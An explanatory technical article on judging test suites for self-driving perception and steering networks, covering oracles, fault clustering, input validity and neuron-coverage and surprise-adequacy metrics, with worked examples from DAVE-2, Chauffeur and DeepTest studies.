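# Measuring the effectiveness of test suites for autonomous vehicle perception

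## Test suites for driving perception and what it means for one to be effective

A self-driving car uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect its surroundings. Neural networks interpret much of the sensor data. Before anyone relies on these networks, engineers have to test them by running them on inputs, such as street photographs or simulated drives, and checking the outputs. A test suite consists of a set of these inputs and an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an output is correct.

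A test suite is effective to the extent that it reveals the faults that would matter on the road. A fault here is a defect in the model, its data or its training that causes a group of wrong outputs. Because nobody has a list of those faults, researchers score suites using substitute measures that they can compute. Since about 2017, they have done a good deal of work to find out whether a suite with a higher score finds more faults.

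### Perception models and steering models

A typical driving system has four modules, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). Sensing collects the raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, including where the car is, where the lanes run, what the traffic light shows and which objects are nearby. Planning predicts how other road users will move and picks a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking. A perception model is a neural network that does all or part of the perception work. An object detector, for instance, draws a labelled box around each pedestrian, while a segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle.

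A steering model maps a camera image directly to a steering angle, without first describing the scene. The best-known one is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) present in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. It has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, and it takes a single image from a front-facing camera. It outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so that driving straight gives zero rather than infinity. The engineers collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its command and the driver's. Ordinary driving contains few examples of recovery from a bad position, so they added shifted and rotated images, labelled with steering commands that would bring the car back within two seconds.

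Academic testers mostly used other data. Udacity, an online education company, released driving recordings labelled with the human driver's steering angle and ran a public contest to predict the angle from the images. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, report 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. The training frames come from five videos totalling 1,694 seconds, or about 28 minutes. (Du and colleagues credit the recordings to NVIDIA's DAVE-2 system, but the listing for one release credits Udacity and Auro Robotics, which seems more likely.) In later testing papers, "Dave" is usually NVIDIA's architecture trained from scratch on these frames, rather than on the 72 hours of driving used to train the original.

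Chauffeur finished third in the Udacity contest. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, describe it as two networks in sequence. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, extracts features from each frame. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier inputs, then takes the features of the previous 100 frames and outputs the steering angle. Shuffling the test frames could change Chauffeur's outputs but not DAVE-2's, so a test suite for Chauffeur has to consist of ordered sequences of frames.

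Both networks are smaller and handle narrower tasks than the driving systems of 2025 and 2026. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs: modular systems, which combine several kinds of sensor and pass a scene description from perception to planning, and end-to-end systems, which go from sensor input to control of the vehicle. A current perception stack outputs many objects at once, with positions and often speeds. Recent end-to-end planners typically read several cameras and output a path for the next few seconds, whereas DAVE-2 outputs one steering value and does not control speed. Its engineers also trained it only on frames in which the driver stayed in lane, so it never learned to choose a turn or give way. The small networks stayed popular in research largely because anyone could download them. Results on them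 are easy to reproduce, but applying those results to a modern stack requires further argument.

### What a suite contains

For a steering model the simplest suite is a list of images, each paired with the angle that a human driver applied at that moment. The usual score is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)² ),

where n is the number of images, θᵢ the driver's angle and θ̂ᵢ the model's. A tester who wants pass or fail has to add a tolerance. A suite for an object detector pairs each image with boxes drawn by human annotators, and a detection passes if it overlaps the right box closely enough. Sensor logs extend this to whole drives, with camera, radar and lidar data in time order.

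Simulated scenarios start from a description instead of a recording. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) specifies each scenario with 32 values for the road, the vehicles, the weather and the surroundings. A simulator renders the images and computes the correct steering angle from the shape of the road.

Offline testing runs a model on fixed data, so its outputs don't affect later inputs. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each command changes the camera images that follow. Ul Haq and colleagues call this online testing. The two methods can give different results because steering errors accumulate only when the car acts on them.

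The oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passes, needs as much scrutiny as the inputs. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) counts a safety violation once the car is 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. NVIDIA's simulator triggered a virtual human intervention at one metre. The same model drifting 1.2 metres from the centre would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

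Single images raise a different difficulty: as Tian and colleagues point out, a car can safely tolerate small variations, so there is usually no one correct angle. They also wanted to test images for which no human had ever steered, such as a sunny frame with artificial rain. They used a metamorphic oracle, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. Rain should leave the right angle roughly where it was, so an altered image passes if

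(θᵢ − θ̂ₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θᵢ is the driver's angle for the original image, θ̂ₜᵢ the model's angle for the altered one, and MSE the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. A small value produces false alarms and a large one lets real errors through. The rule has an awkward side effect, too: a model that steers badly on the original images has a larger MSE and so gets a looser tolerance.

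Labels can also be missing. Roboflow's *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020) corrects a separate Udacity dataset for object detection that lacked labels for thousands of pedestrians, cyclists, cars and traffic lights. Roboflow sells tools for such datasets, so it had a reason to advertise the correction. If a test used labels with gaps like these, a detector would not be penalized for missing an unlabelled cyclist, but detecting that cyclist would count as a false alarm.

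### A good model, a good suite and a safe car

People use test results to judge the quality of the model, the quality of the test suite and the safety of the car, which are three different things. Model quality is how often the outputs are right across the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is intended for. Suite quality is how many of the important faults the suite would reveal. Safety depends on how the whole vehicle behaves in traffic, so a detector that loses a pedestrian for a single frame may do no harm if the planner still has the pedestrian's position from the previous frame.

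How often a car steers itself is easily confused with how safely it drives. In NVIDIA's road test, Bojarski and colleagues report that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That figure describes one car on one kind of route and doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining 2% was. In their simulator, they counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving. By that formula, 98% would mean twelve interventions an hour.

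The most important mistake to avoid here is confusing the quality of the model with the effectiveness of the suite. In an invented example, one steering model turns late when the sun is low and loses the lane in tight left bends. A second model has neither fault. Both pass 99% of ordinary frames, but the faulty model passes only 40% of frames that show low sun or a tight left bend. One suite holds 1,000 frames of straight motorway at noon. The other holds 700 such frames, plus 150 with low sun and 150 with tight left bends.

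| | Motorway suite | Mixed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model with two faults | 99% | 81% |
| Model without them | 99% | 99% |

Three of the four cells show a pass rate of 99%, and one of those three belongs to a model that is unsafe on a mountain road in the evening. Someone who sees only the pass rate can't tell which cell it came from. A low pass rate doesn't prove that a suite is good, either. The 180 or so extra failures in the mixed suite come from two faults, and the model would have scored the same 81% on a suite with 300 low-sun frames and no bends, which would have exposed only one of those faults.

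Du and colleagues scored a baseline that predicts a steering angle of zero, straight ahead, for every camera image. On real driving data from the Udacity test set, its RMSE was 0.2076, only about twice the 0.0986 of NVIDIA's architecture. The best network Du and colleagues built scored 0.0709. When every prediction is zero, the RMSE equals the root mean square of the driver's steering angles, so it approaches zero as the road straightens. The baseline's RMSE was higher on the training frames, at 0.2716, because the test drive required gentler steering than the training drives.

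The range of weather is even narrower. Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny conditions in the Udacity test data, and Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2024), in *Udacity Dataset*, also describe clear daytime weather. Even running all the unaltered images could not reveal a fault that appears only in rain.

### Why researchers fall back on proxies

In principle, a test suite's effectiveness is the number of faults it reveals divided by the number of faults that matter. Testers can try to count the revealed faults by grouping failures that share a cause, but they can't count the total. No programmer wrote the rules inside a trained network, so there is no specification to check line by line, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

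If each of the 32 attributes in Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios could take just two values, in any combination, there would be about 4.3 billion scenarios. Their experiments covered a little over 700 scenarios in around 350 hours of simulation, or about half an hour each. At that rate, simulating all 4.3 billion would take about 245,000 years on one machine. Real attributes often have more than two values, though traffic rules and physics exclude some combinations, and two scenarios with identical settings can still differ in details such as a shadow or a parked van.

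A proxy, or adequacy measure, is a number a tester can compute for a suite without knowing the faults. One example is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the suite activates above a threshold. Other proxies count the driving situations in a suite or the deliberately planted faults it catches. Testers who use a proxy assume that a suite with a higher number would reveal more of the unknown faults. This assumption may be plausible, but it needs to be checked for each proxy.

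### How to check a proxy

The basic check is to build many suites for the same model, compute the proxy for each, count what each finds, and test whether the two numbers are correlated. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, did this for seven proxies and nine pairs of model and dataset, including Dave and Chauffeur on the Udacity frames. For each pair they drew 500 random suites at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). Most suites mixed natural inputs with adversarial ones (inputs altered to make the model err) in random proportions, and others held only natural inputs. The computation took more than six months.

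To compare the two lists of numbers they used the Spearman correlation, which looks only at rankings. Take five suites and rank them from 1 to 5 by proxy score, then again by faults found. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of suite i, and no suites tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) ).

Suppose five suites rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the proxy and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on faults. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Rankings suit this purpose because the hope is only that suites with more coverage find more faults, not that every ten points of coverage adds a fixed number of faults.

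Chen and colleagues call a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate up to 0.7, strong up to 0.9 and extremely strong above that. The size of a correlation matters more than its statistical significance. With 500 suites, a correlation of about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level, but a proxy that weak would be little help in choosing between two suites.

All the suites in a comparison must be the same size. A larger suite tends to activate more neurons and expose more faults because it contains more inputs, so coverage and faults would rise together even if coverage were useless as a guide. Earlier studies did not control for size. They added an equal number of adversarial inputs to a set of natural ones, saw coverage go up and concluded that coverage responds to adversarial inputs.

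Chen and colleagues reran the comparison with the missing control, using a network that classifies small photographs and a fine-grained variant of neuron coverage. The original 5,000 images gave 58.53% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%. The increase that looked like a response to adversarial inputs was therefore no larger than the increase from adding the same number of ordinary images.

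Two test suites with the same number of frames can differ in variety, because driving frames come from video and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A thousand consecutive frames show less variety than a thousand frames from a thousand different roads. NVIDIA's engineers kept only ten frames a second for training because a higher rate would have added images with little new in them.

The check also needs suites that differ in the errors they find. When Chen and colleagues used only natural inputs, many of the models made so few errors that the error share barely varied between suites. With so little variation, a weak correlation may be due to the suites as much as to the proxy. Adding adversarial inputs restores the variation, but most of the errors used to test the proxy are then deliberately induced.

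Chen and colleagues measured effectiveness as the share of inputs on which the model errs, which a computer can calculate automatically. That share counts failures, not defects, so 200 failures in a suite of 1,000 frames may come from 200 separate defects or from just one, such as a bend in the road that the model always gets wrong.

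## What counts as a fault in a learned driving model

A failure is a wrong output or unsafe event that a tester can observe, and a fault is the defect that causes it. In ordinary code, the fault is in something a programmer wrote. For example, if a program converts kilometres per hour to metres per second by dividing by 3.5 instead of 3.6, a tester could record many wrong speeds, but they would all come from one statement, and correcting it would fix them all.

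A fault in a trained network can't be traced to a faulty program statement, because the network's behaviour depends on parameters, often hundreds of thousands or more, whose values come from training. The defect is often a gap in the training data. If the recorded drives contain no low sun, the network may steer badly on thousands of low-sun frames, and nothing in its parameters marks what was missing.

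Tian and colleagues' DeepTest experiment shows that errors can be concentrated in one model under one condition. They tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity contest entries, Rambo and Epoch, on frames altered with fog, rain, blur and similar effects. Of the 6,339 errors, 4,112 came from Rambo in fog. Chauffeur made 201 errors in fog and Epoch made 135. Rambo's input is the difference between consecutive frames. Fog lowers contrast, which would shrink those differences. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, one design choice accounts for almost two-thirds of the errors in the experiment.

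Engineers usually repair a network by retraining it. Tian and colleagues added two-thirds of their foggy and rainy frames to Epoch's training data and tested on the rest. The mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, which is consistent with the fault being a lack of such weather in the original training data. But the split was random and all the frames came from one recording, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test frames, which weakens the evidence. The error on unaltered frames also fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. Retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so retraining to fix one group of failures may remove others or create new ones.

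A workable definition of a fault is whatever makes a group of failures respond to the same remedy. It leaves open how finely to divide the groups. Failures in low sun could count as one fault, or as two if glare on wet asphalt is separated from long shadows across the lane.

### Two suites compared

In this invented example, an object detector is tested on two suites of 1,000 images each. Suite A produces 40 failures, and in each one the detector misses a car or pedestrian in low sun. Suite B produces 10 failures, two from each of five causes. The severity scores below, from 1 to 10, are an engineer's judgement of how much harm each fault could do on the road.

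| Suite | Cause | Failures | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses cars and pedestrians in low sun | 40 | 10 |
| B | Labels a van as a lorry | 2 | 1 |
| B | Misses a parked bicycle | 2 | 1 |
| B | Misses a traffic cone | 2 | 2 |
| B | Misses a half-hidden speed sign | 2 | 2 |
| B | Reports an overhanging branch as an obstacle | 2 | 3 |

Suite A leads 40 to 10 by failure count, and suite B leads 5 to 1 by fault count. Counting each fault's severity once puts suite A ahead 10 to 9, but a small scoring change could reverse that. An engineer worried about sudden braking might score the branch at 5 instead of 3, which would put suite B ahead 11 to 10. Multiplying severity by the number of failures would put suite A ahead 400 to 18, but most of that gap comes from how many low-sun images someone happened to include in suite A.

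Having 40 failures helps engineers work out what the low-sun images have in common, whereas two missed cones might be a coincidence. But if retraining fixes the low-sun fault, suite A will no longer produce any failures, even though the other five faults will still be in the detector.

Severity also depends on what the car does next. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, count failures at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a collision, driving too close to an obstacle or leaving the lane. They warn that a high failure count can hide safety problems if the tests cover a narrow range of conditions. They instead place each scenario on a two-dimensional map, according to the features that most affect the outcome, and measure the area that the failing scenarios occupy. Forty near-identical failures would cover hardly more area than one. However, they still judge their measures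 by how well these correlate with the number of bugs detected, the same count they criticise.

### Estimating faults by clustering

Unlike in the example, testers of a real model see the failures without knowing their causes. They usually sort the failures into groups of similar images and count the groups. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, did this for six pairs of image classifier and dataset, covering handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and small photographs. Their procedure has five steps.

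1. Run the classifier on its training and test images and keep every image it gets wrong.
2. Pass each of these through VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large general photo collection, and record 512 numbers that describe shapes, colours and the like. Add the true class and the class that the tested model predicted.
3. Compress the resulting 514 numbers to a few with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
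4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as noise. Discard the noise.
5. Score a test suite by the number of clusters from which it contains at least one image.

ResNet20, a standard network trained on the small photographs, made 1,384 test errors and 2,191 training errors. The procedure found 177 clusters among them, which is its estimate of the number of faults. A network for house numbers made more test errors (3,009) but had fewer estimated faults (147).

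To check whether a cluster behaves like a fault, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two of the models on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster. They tested each retrained model on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each model, with five random splits per cluster. The original models had got all of these images wrong, so accuracy started at zero.

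| Model | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The gap supports the idea that images in a cluster share a remedy, but it doesn't prove that they share a single cause. Retraining on some images would tend to improve results on similar-looking images with the same label anyway. Aghababaeyan and colleagues attribute the gains on other clusters to related faults, but some of those gains may be chance. The original model had failed on all the test images, and a retrained network will get some borderline cases right whatever images were added. The check also covers only large clusters, which had enough images for retraining.

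Whether a study counts failures or faults can change whether a proxy appears to track a suite's effectiveness. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of errors in a suite and either its diversity or its coverage. When they counted faults instead, as clusters of errors, one diversity measure correlated with the count, weakly but significantly, for every model and suite size. They computed both the diversity and the clusters from VGG-16 features, so varied images might hit more clusters automatically, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. To check, they clustered all the test images for two models, including those the model classified correctly, and compared the number of those clusters in a suite with its number of faults. The correlations ran from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was both positive and significant.

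VGG-16 describes how an image looks, which may differ from why the tested model got it wrong. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) presents HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks), which uses the tested model's own internals. For each failing image, layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it, producing one heatmap per layer. HUDD clusters each layer's heatmaps by similarity and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Engineers then look through each cluster, name the situation it shows and judge how likely and how dangerous it is. HUDD also picks unlabelled images close to the clusters for people to label and add to the training data.

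Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) report that their tool, HUDD, found all the distinct root causes of errors in their tests on automotive networks. Checking such a claim requires a list of causes, and no such list exists for real roads. HUDD has an advantage for steering because it works for models that output a number as well as for classifiers. The procedure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues uses the true and predicted class, which a steering model doesn't have, so a tester would have to substitute something like the size and direction of the steering error.

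### How settings change the fault count

The number of faults counted depends on the clustering algorithm's settings. In the invented example, each cause in suite B has only two images. If a tester clustered the two suites separately and set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to three, the algorithm would label all ten failures in suite B as noise, leaving suite A with one fault and suite B with none. With a minimum of two, suite B could have five faults, but suite A's 40 low-sun images might split into several small clusters and be counted as more than one fault.

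Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all known failures together before scoring any suite. This loses fewer causes than clustering each suite separately, because a cause with two images in one suite may have thirty in the whole pool. Causes that are rare in the pool are still discarded as noise, which made up about 3% to 9% of each model's test errors. The researchers regard the cluster count as a lower bound on the number of faults and think this acceptable because frequent faults matter more to testers. That is harder to accept for driving, where a fault that appears once in a million frames could kill somebody.

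They tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each model and dataset and chose those with the best scores on two measures of clustering quality, backed by a look at the clusters themselves. One of the measures is the silhouette score, which for a single image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and negative when an image sits nearer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own. The chosen settings averaged between 0.64 and 0.75. A high score means tidy groups, but a tidy group can still mix two causes, and one cause can produce two tidy groups. Since the true and predicted classes are among the features, a single problem with glare could appear as one cluster for missed cars and another for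 missed cyclists.

The tester also has to choose a clustering method. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) considers several clustering pipelines, some of which draw on HUDD's heatmap approach, and two pipelines may sort the same failures into different numbers of groups. A fault count therefore means little unless the tester reports how it was produced, and a comparison of two suites is more convincing if the same suite reveals more faults under several reasonable settings.

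### Tolerances for steering angles

Clustering starts from a list of failures, which the oracle determines. DeepTest's metamorphic oracle passes an altered image if the squared difference between the model's steering angle and the human driver's is at most λ times the model's mean squared error (MSE) on the original images. Tian and colleagues rejected a stricter rule, which required the output to stay the same after the alteration, because it would raise too many false alarms.

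The rule compares the model with the driver, and the model's output for the original image affects the result only through the average. If the model was already far off on the original, the foggy version will usually fail, even if the fog didn't change the output. Comparing the two outputs directly would isolate the effect of the fog, but a model that steers off the road in both versions would pass.

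The tolerance is wide. Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 is the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the value used for their main results, the permitted error is √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. With λ = 1, it is about 6 degrees.

For simple alterations such as rotation, blur or a change of brightness, they added a filter. A large rotation can change what the right angle is, so they counted errors only for alterations that met

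|MSEₜ − MSE| ≤ ε,

where MSEₜ is the model's mean squared error over all images altered in that way. The filter removes many false alarms, but it has an unfortunate side effect. If darkening the image makes the model fail almost everywhere, MSEₜ rises, the filter excludes darkening, and the worst weakness drops out of the count. Fog and rain were exempt from the filter, which is why Rambo's thousands of errors in fog appear at all.

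The number of reported errors, across all three models, depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple alterations (ε = 0.03) | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

Tightening the tolerance from λ = 5 to λ = 1 multiplies the errors from simple alterations by about 70, but only doubles those from fog. Simple alterations appear to be the biggest problem at λ = 1, but cause almost no errors at λ = 10. At λ = 5, changing the filter's ε from 0.01 to 0.05 also raises the count for simple alterations from 95 to 641.

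Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on a single threshold. Tang and colleagues describe work by Jahangirova and colleagues that combines 26 measures of driving quality into one oracle. Each measure still needs a limit, but one badly chosen limit should affect the oracle's verdict less.

### False alarms and wrong labels

Tian and colleagues checked their 6,339 reported errors by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, meaning that the model's angle was safe. Fog errors weigh heavily in that average. The rate was 0.8% for fog, 3.1% for rain and 8.2% for the simple alterations. They acknowledge that the check was subjective. It also covered only reported errors, so it doesn't measure how many unsafe angles went unreported because of the wide tolerance.

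Wrong labels also cause false alarms, which make up a larger share of recorded failures as models improve. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of 1,000 images and annotators have mislabelled 2% of them. The test would record about 30 failures, but in 20 of them the detector would be right and the label wrong. Halving the detector's real error rate would only reduce the total to about 25. Steering labels can cause a similar problem, because the angle recorded when a driver swerves round a pothole would be wrong on a smooth road.

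Clustering doesn't remove these false alarms and may make them look more credible. If annotators regularly skipped distant cyclists, the detector's correct detections of them would form a compact cluster of similar images, as a real fault would. Someone has to inspect the images to tell the two apart.

### Inputs that cannot count as evidence

Engineers learn little from a failure if the image could never reach the car's camera or if no human could say what it shows. Among other simple changes, DeepTest enlarged frames up to six times and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. A fixed camera on an upright car would produce neither kind of image. Generated images raise the same concern on a larger scale, because the tools that produce them search for images that the model gets wrong.

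Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's own set. A valid input can be unrealistic, such as an oddly coloured dog that is still recognisable as a dog. Both validity and realism matter for driving. A purple road with clear lane markings is a valid input, but testing on it provides little evidence about real roads. Fog thick enough to hide the lane is realistic but invalid, because even a human could not supply the right steering angle. The proper response is to slow down, which a model that only steers cannot do.

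Riccio and Tonella tested five image generators. Two change pixels directly, two use generative networks, and one converts a digit into a line drawing, bends the lines and converts it back. Each generator produced 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of photographed house numbers, all starting from fives. Four of them also produced 20 images each from pizza photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The tested classifier had "failed" on every image. The researchers then asked 220 people recruited online what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped those on which the two disagreed about validity.

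Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid. People accepted 96% of the handwritten digits and about 81% of the house numbers. Wrong labels were a larger problem than invalid images. An image generated from a five keeps the label "five", but on average people still saw the original digit in only 38% of the valid house numbers. In the rest, the expected answer was wrong, so the recorded failure was unreliable.

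Sinvad, one of the generators based on a generative network, reported 100 errors on images of house numbers. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 images and judged 67 of those valid. Only 9% of the valid images still showed a five, so about six of the 100 reported errors were confirmed. A clustering program given all 100 images could easily have found several "faults" among those that the classifier had read correctly.

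The automated checks only partly solved the problem, matching human judgments of validity 78% of the time. Both checks use a network trained to compress and rebuild the training images, and they reject any image it rebuilds badly, so in effect they measure how closely an image resembles the training data. They rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from the line-drawing generator, although people found 61% of them valid. They also accepted every ImageNet picture from Sinvad, while people accepted only 60%.

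SelfOracle, one of the two checks, was originally a tool for spotting unusual inputs to self-driving cars, though Riccio and Tonella didn't test driving images. If a steering model were trained only on sunny roads, such a check might well reject a clear frame of a snowy road. That frame would be a valid test, and the missing snow in the training data may be the fault that the tester needs to find.

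## Coverage measured inside the network

To measure coverage, a tester runs the suite through the network, records how strongly its neurons respond and computes a score from those responses. Unlike counting faults, this doesn't require correct labels, a clustering procedure or people to look at the images.

### Neuron coverage

A neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is its activation. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 together with DeepXplore, a tool that generates test images. For a suite T and a threshold t, it is

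NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of neurons and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, on a scale where the weakest neuron in the layer gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, print the formula with "for all x" instead of "for at least one x". Taken literally, that would count only neurons that every image activates, and adding images could never raise the score, so it is presumably a slip.

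Their worked example uses a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. On a single input, four of the six neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. Only one exceeds 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 0.17. The activations below are invented, but the first row reproduces those two results.

| | Hidden 1 | Hidden 2 | Hidden 3 | Hidden 4 | Hidden 5 | Output |
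|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second image | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A suite with both images covers five of the six neurons at threshold 0 and three of the six at 0.75. The strongest neuron in a layer always gets 1, even if it responds weakly, so the score depends on the pattern of activity within a layer, not on how strong that activity is overall.

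Coverage figures from different papers are hard to compare. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested DAVE-2 on suites of 100 unaltered frames and measured an average coverage of 78% at threshold 0, 13% at 0.2, 2.5% at 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.75. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measured 79.55% for the same architecture at threshold 0.5. They used all 5,614 Udacity test frames, which explains part of the gap, but they also counted neurons differently. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions. Kim, Feldt and Yoo's total of 1,560 neurons fits a count of one per filter, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues' 82,669 fits a count of one for each position of each filter.

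### Finer divisions of a neuron's output

With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed several finer measures under the name DeepGauge. Most of them start by recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and computes

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|).

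Boundary coverage looks outside the range instead:

NBC = (neurons pushed below their range + neurons pushed above it) / (2 · |N|).

Strong activation coverage counts only the neurons pushed above their range and divides that number by |N|. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k strongest in their layer for at least one image.

Suppose a neuron's activation ran from 0 to 10 in training, that range is divided into five equal sections (k = 5), and four test images produce activations of 1, 1.5, 7 and 12. The first two fall in the same section and the third in another, so the suite covers two of the five sections. The fourth is above the range and counts only towards boundary and strong activation coverage. Researchers usually set k to 1,000. Each image can reach at most one section per neuron, so a suite of 100 images can cover at most 10% of the sections.

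### Surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo developed surprise adequacy, a measure that compares each test image with the images used to train the network. The version that works for steering models, likelihood-based surprise, has four steps.

1. Choose one layer of the network and record its activations for every training image. The list of activations for one image is its activation trace. Drop neurons whose activation hardly varies.
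2. For a new image x, estimate how densely the training traces lie around its trace: f(x) = (1/m) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)). Here m is the number of training images, α(x) is the trace of x, and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two traces are close together.
3. Take the negative logarithm, LSA(x) = −log f(x), so that a rarer trace has a higher surprise.
4. Choose an upper bound U and divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one image from the suite.

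With natural logarithms, an image with a density of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6, and one with a density of 10⁻¹⁰ has a surprise of 23. If U is 100 and there are ten buckets, these two images fall in the first and third, so coverage is 20%. An image with a density of 10⁻⁶⁰ has a surprise of 138, which is above U, so it doesn't count.

The bound is meant to exclude images that are highly surprising but not useful, such as a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. Like an automated validity check, though, it can also exclude valid images of conditions missing from the training data.

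Distance-based surprise is an alternative for classifiers. It divides the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. DAVE-2 and Chauffeur predict steering angles, which have no classes, so the measure doesn't apply to them.

### The argument from code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that its tests execute, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe neuron coverage as an analogy to it. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

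1. A test can't reveal a fault in code that it doesn't execute.
2. Neurons are to a network what statements are to a program, each doing its own part of the work.
3. So a suite can't reveal faults in neurons that it leaves inactive.
4. A suite that activates more neurons will therefore tend to reveal more faults.

The first premise is close to a logical truth, but the second is much weaker. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to visualisation research showing that a single neuron may respond to cats, foxes and cars. Neurons in a layer also work jointly. A program statement that doesn't run usually contributes nothing, but an inactive neuron passes a low value to the next layer, which helps to determine the output. If a steering model fails in low sun because its training data had no low-sun frames, those frames may well activate the same neurons as frames taken at noon.

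Even if each neuron did detect one feature, the last step would be doubtful. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A suite with a single image containing both would cover both neurons without ever testing the model on a stop sign on an empty road. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a suite can reach full coverage with just the one in which all are active. Code coverage, on which the analogy is based, also has a mixed record. According to Chen and colleagues, Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and test effectiveness in Java programs once they held suite size constant.

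Surprise is based on a different idea, that a trained model is more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs. This idea is easier to check, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested it on two image classifiers. On unaltered test images of handwritten digits and small photographs, the classifiers were less accurate on the sets whose images were more surprising.

That result concerns single images, but surprise coverage scores a whole suite by how many buckets, or ranges of surprise values, its images fill. Five hundred very surprising images in three buckets score lower than ten images in ten buckets. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with a classifier of small photographs. Many altered images had higher surprise values than the natural ones, but those values were so close together that they filled few buckets.

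### The first evidence

DeepXplore alters images until several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, and it uses neuron coverage to guide the search. Pei and colleagues reported that the images it found also raised coverage. A year later, Tian and colleagues' DeepTest used coverage to guide its choice of altered driving frames. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepTest's results as preliminary evidence that coverage correlates with defect detection.

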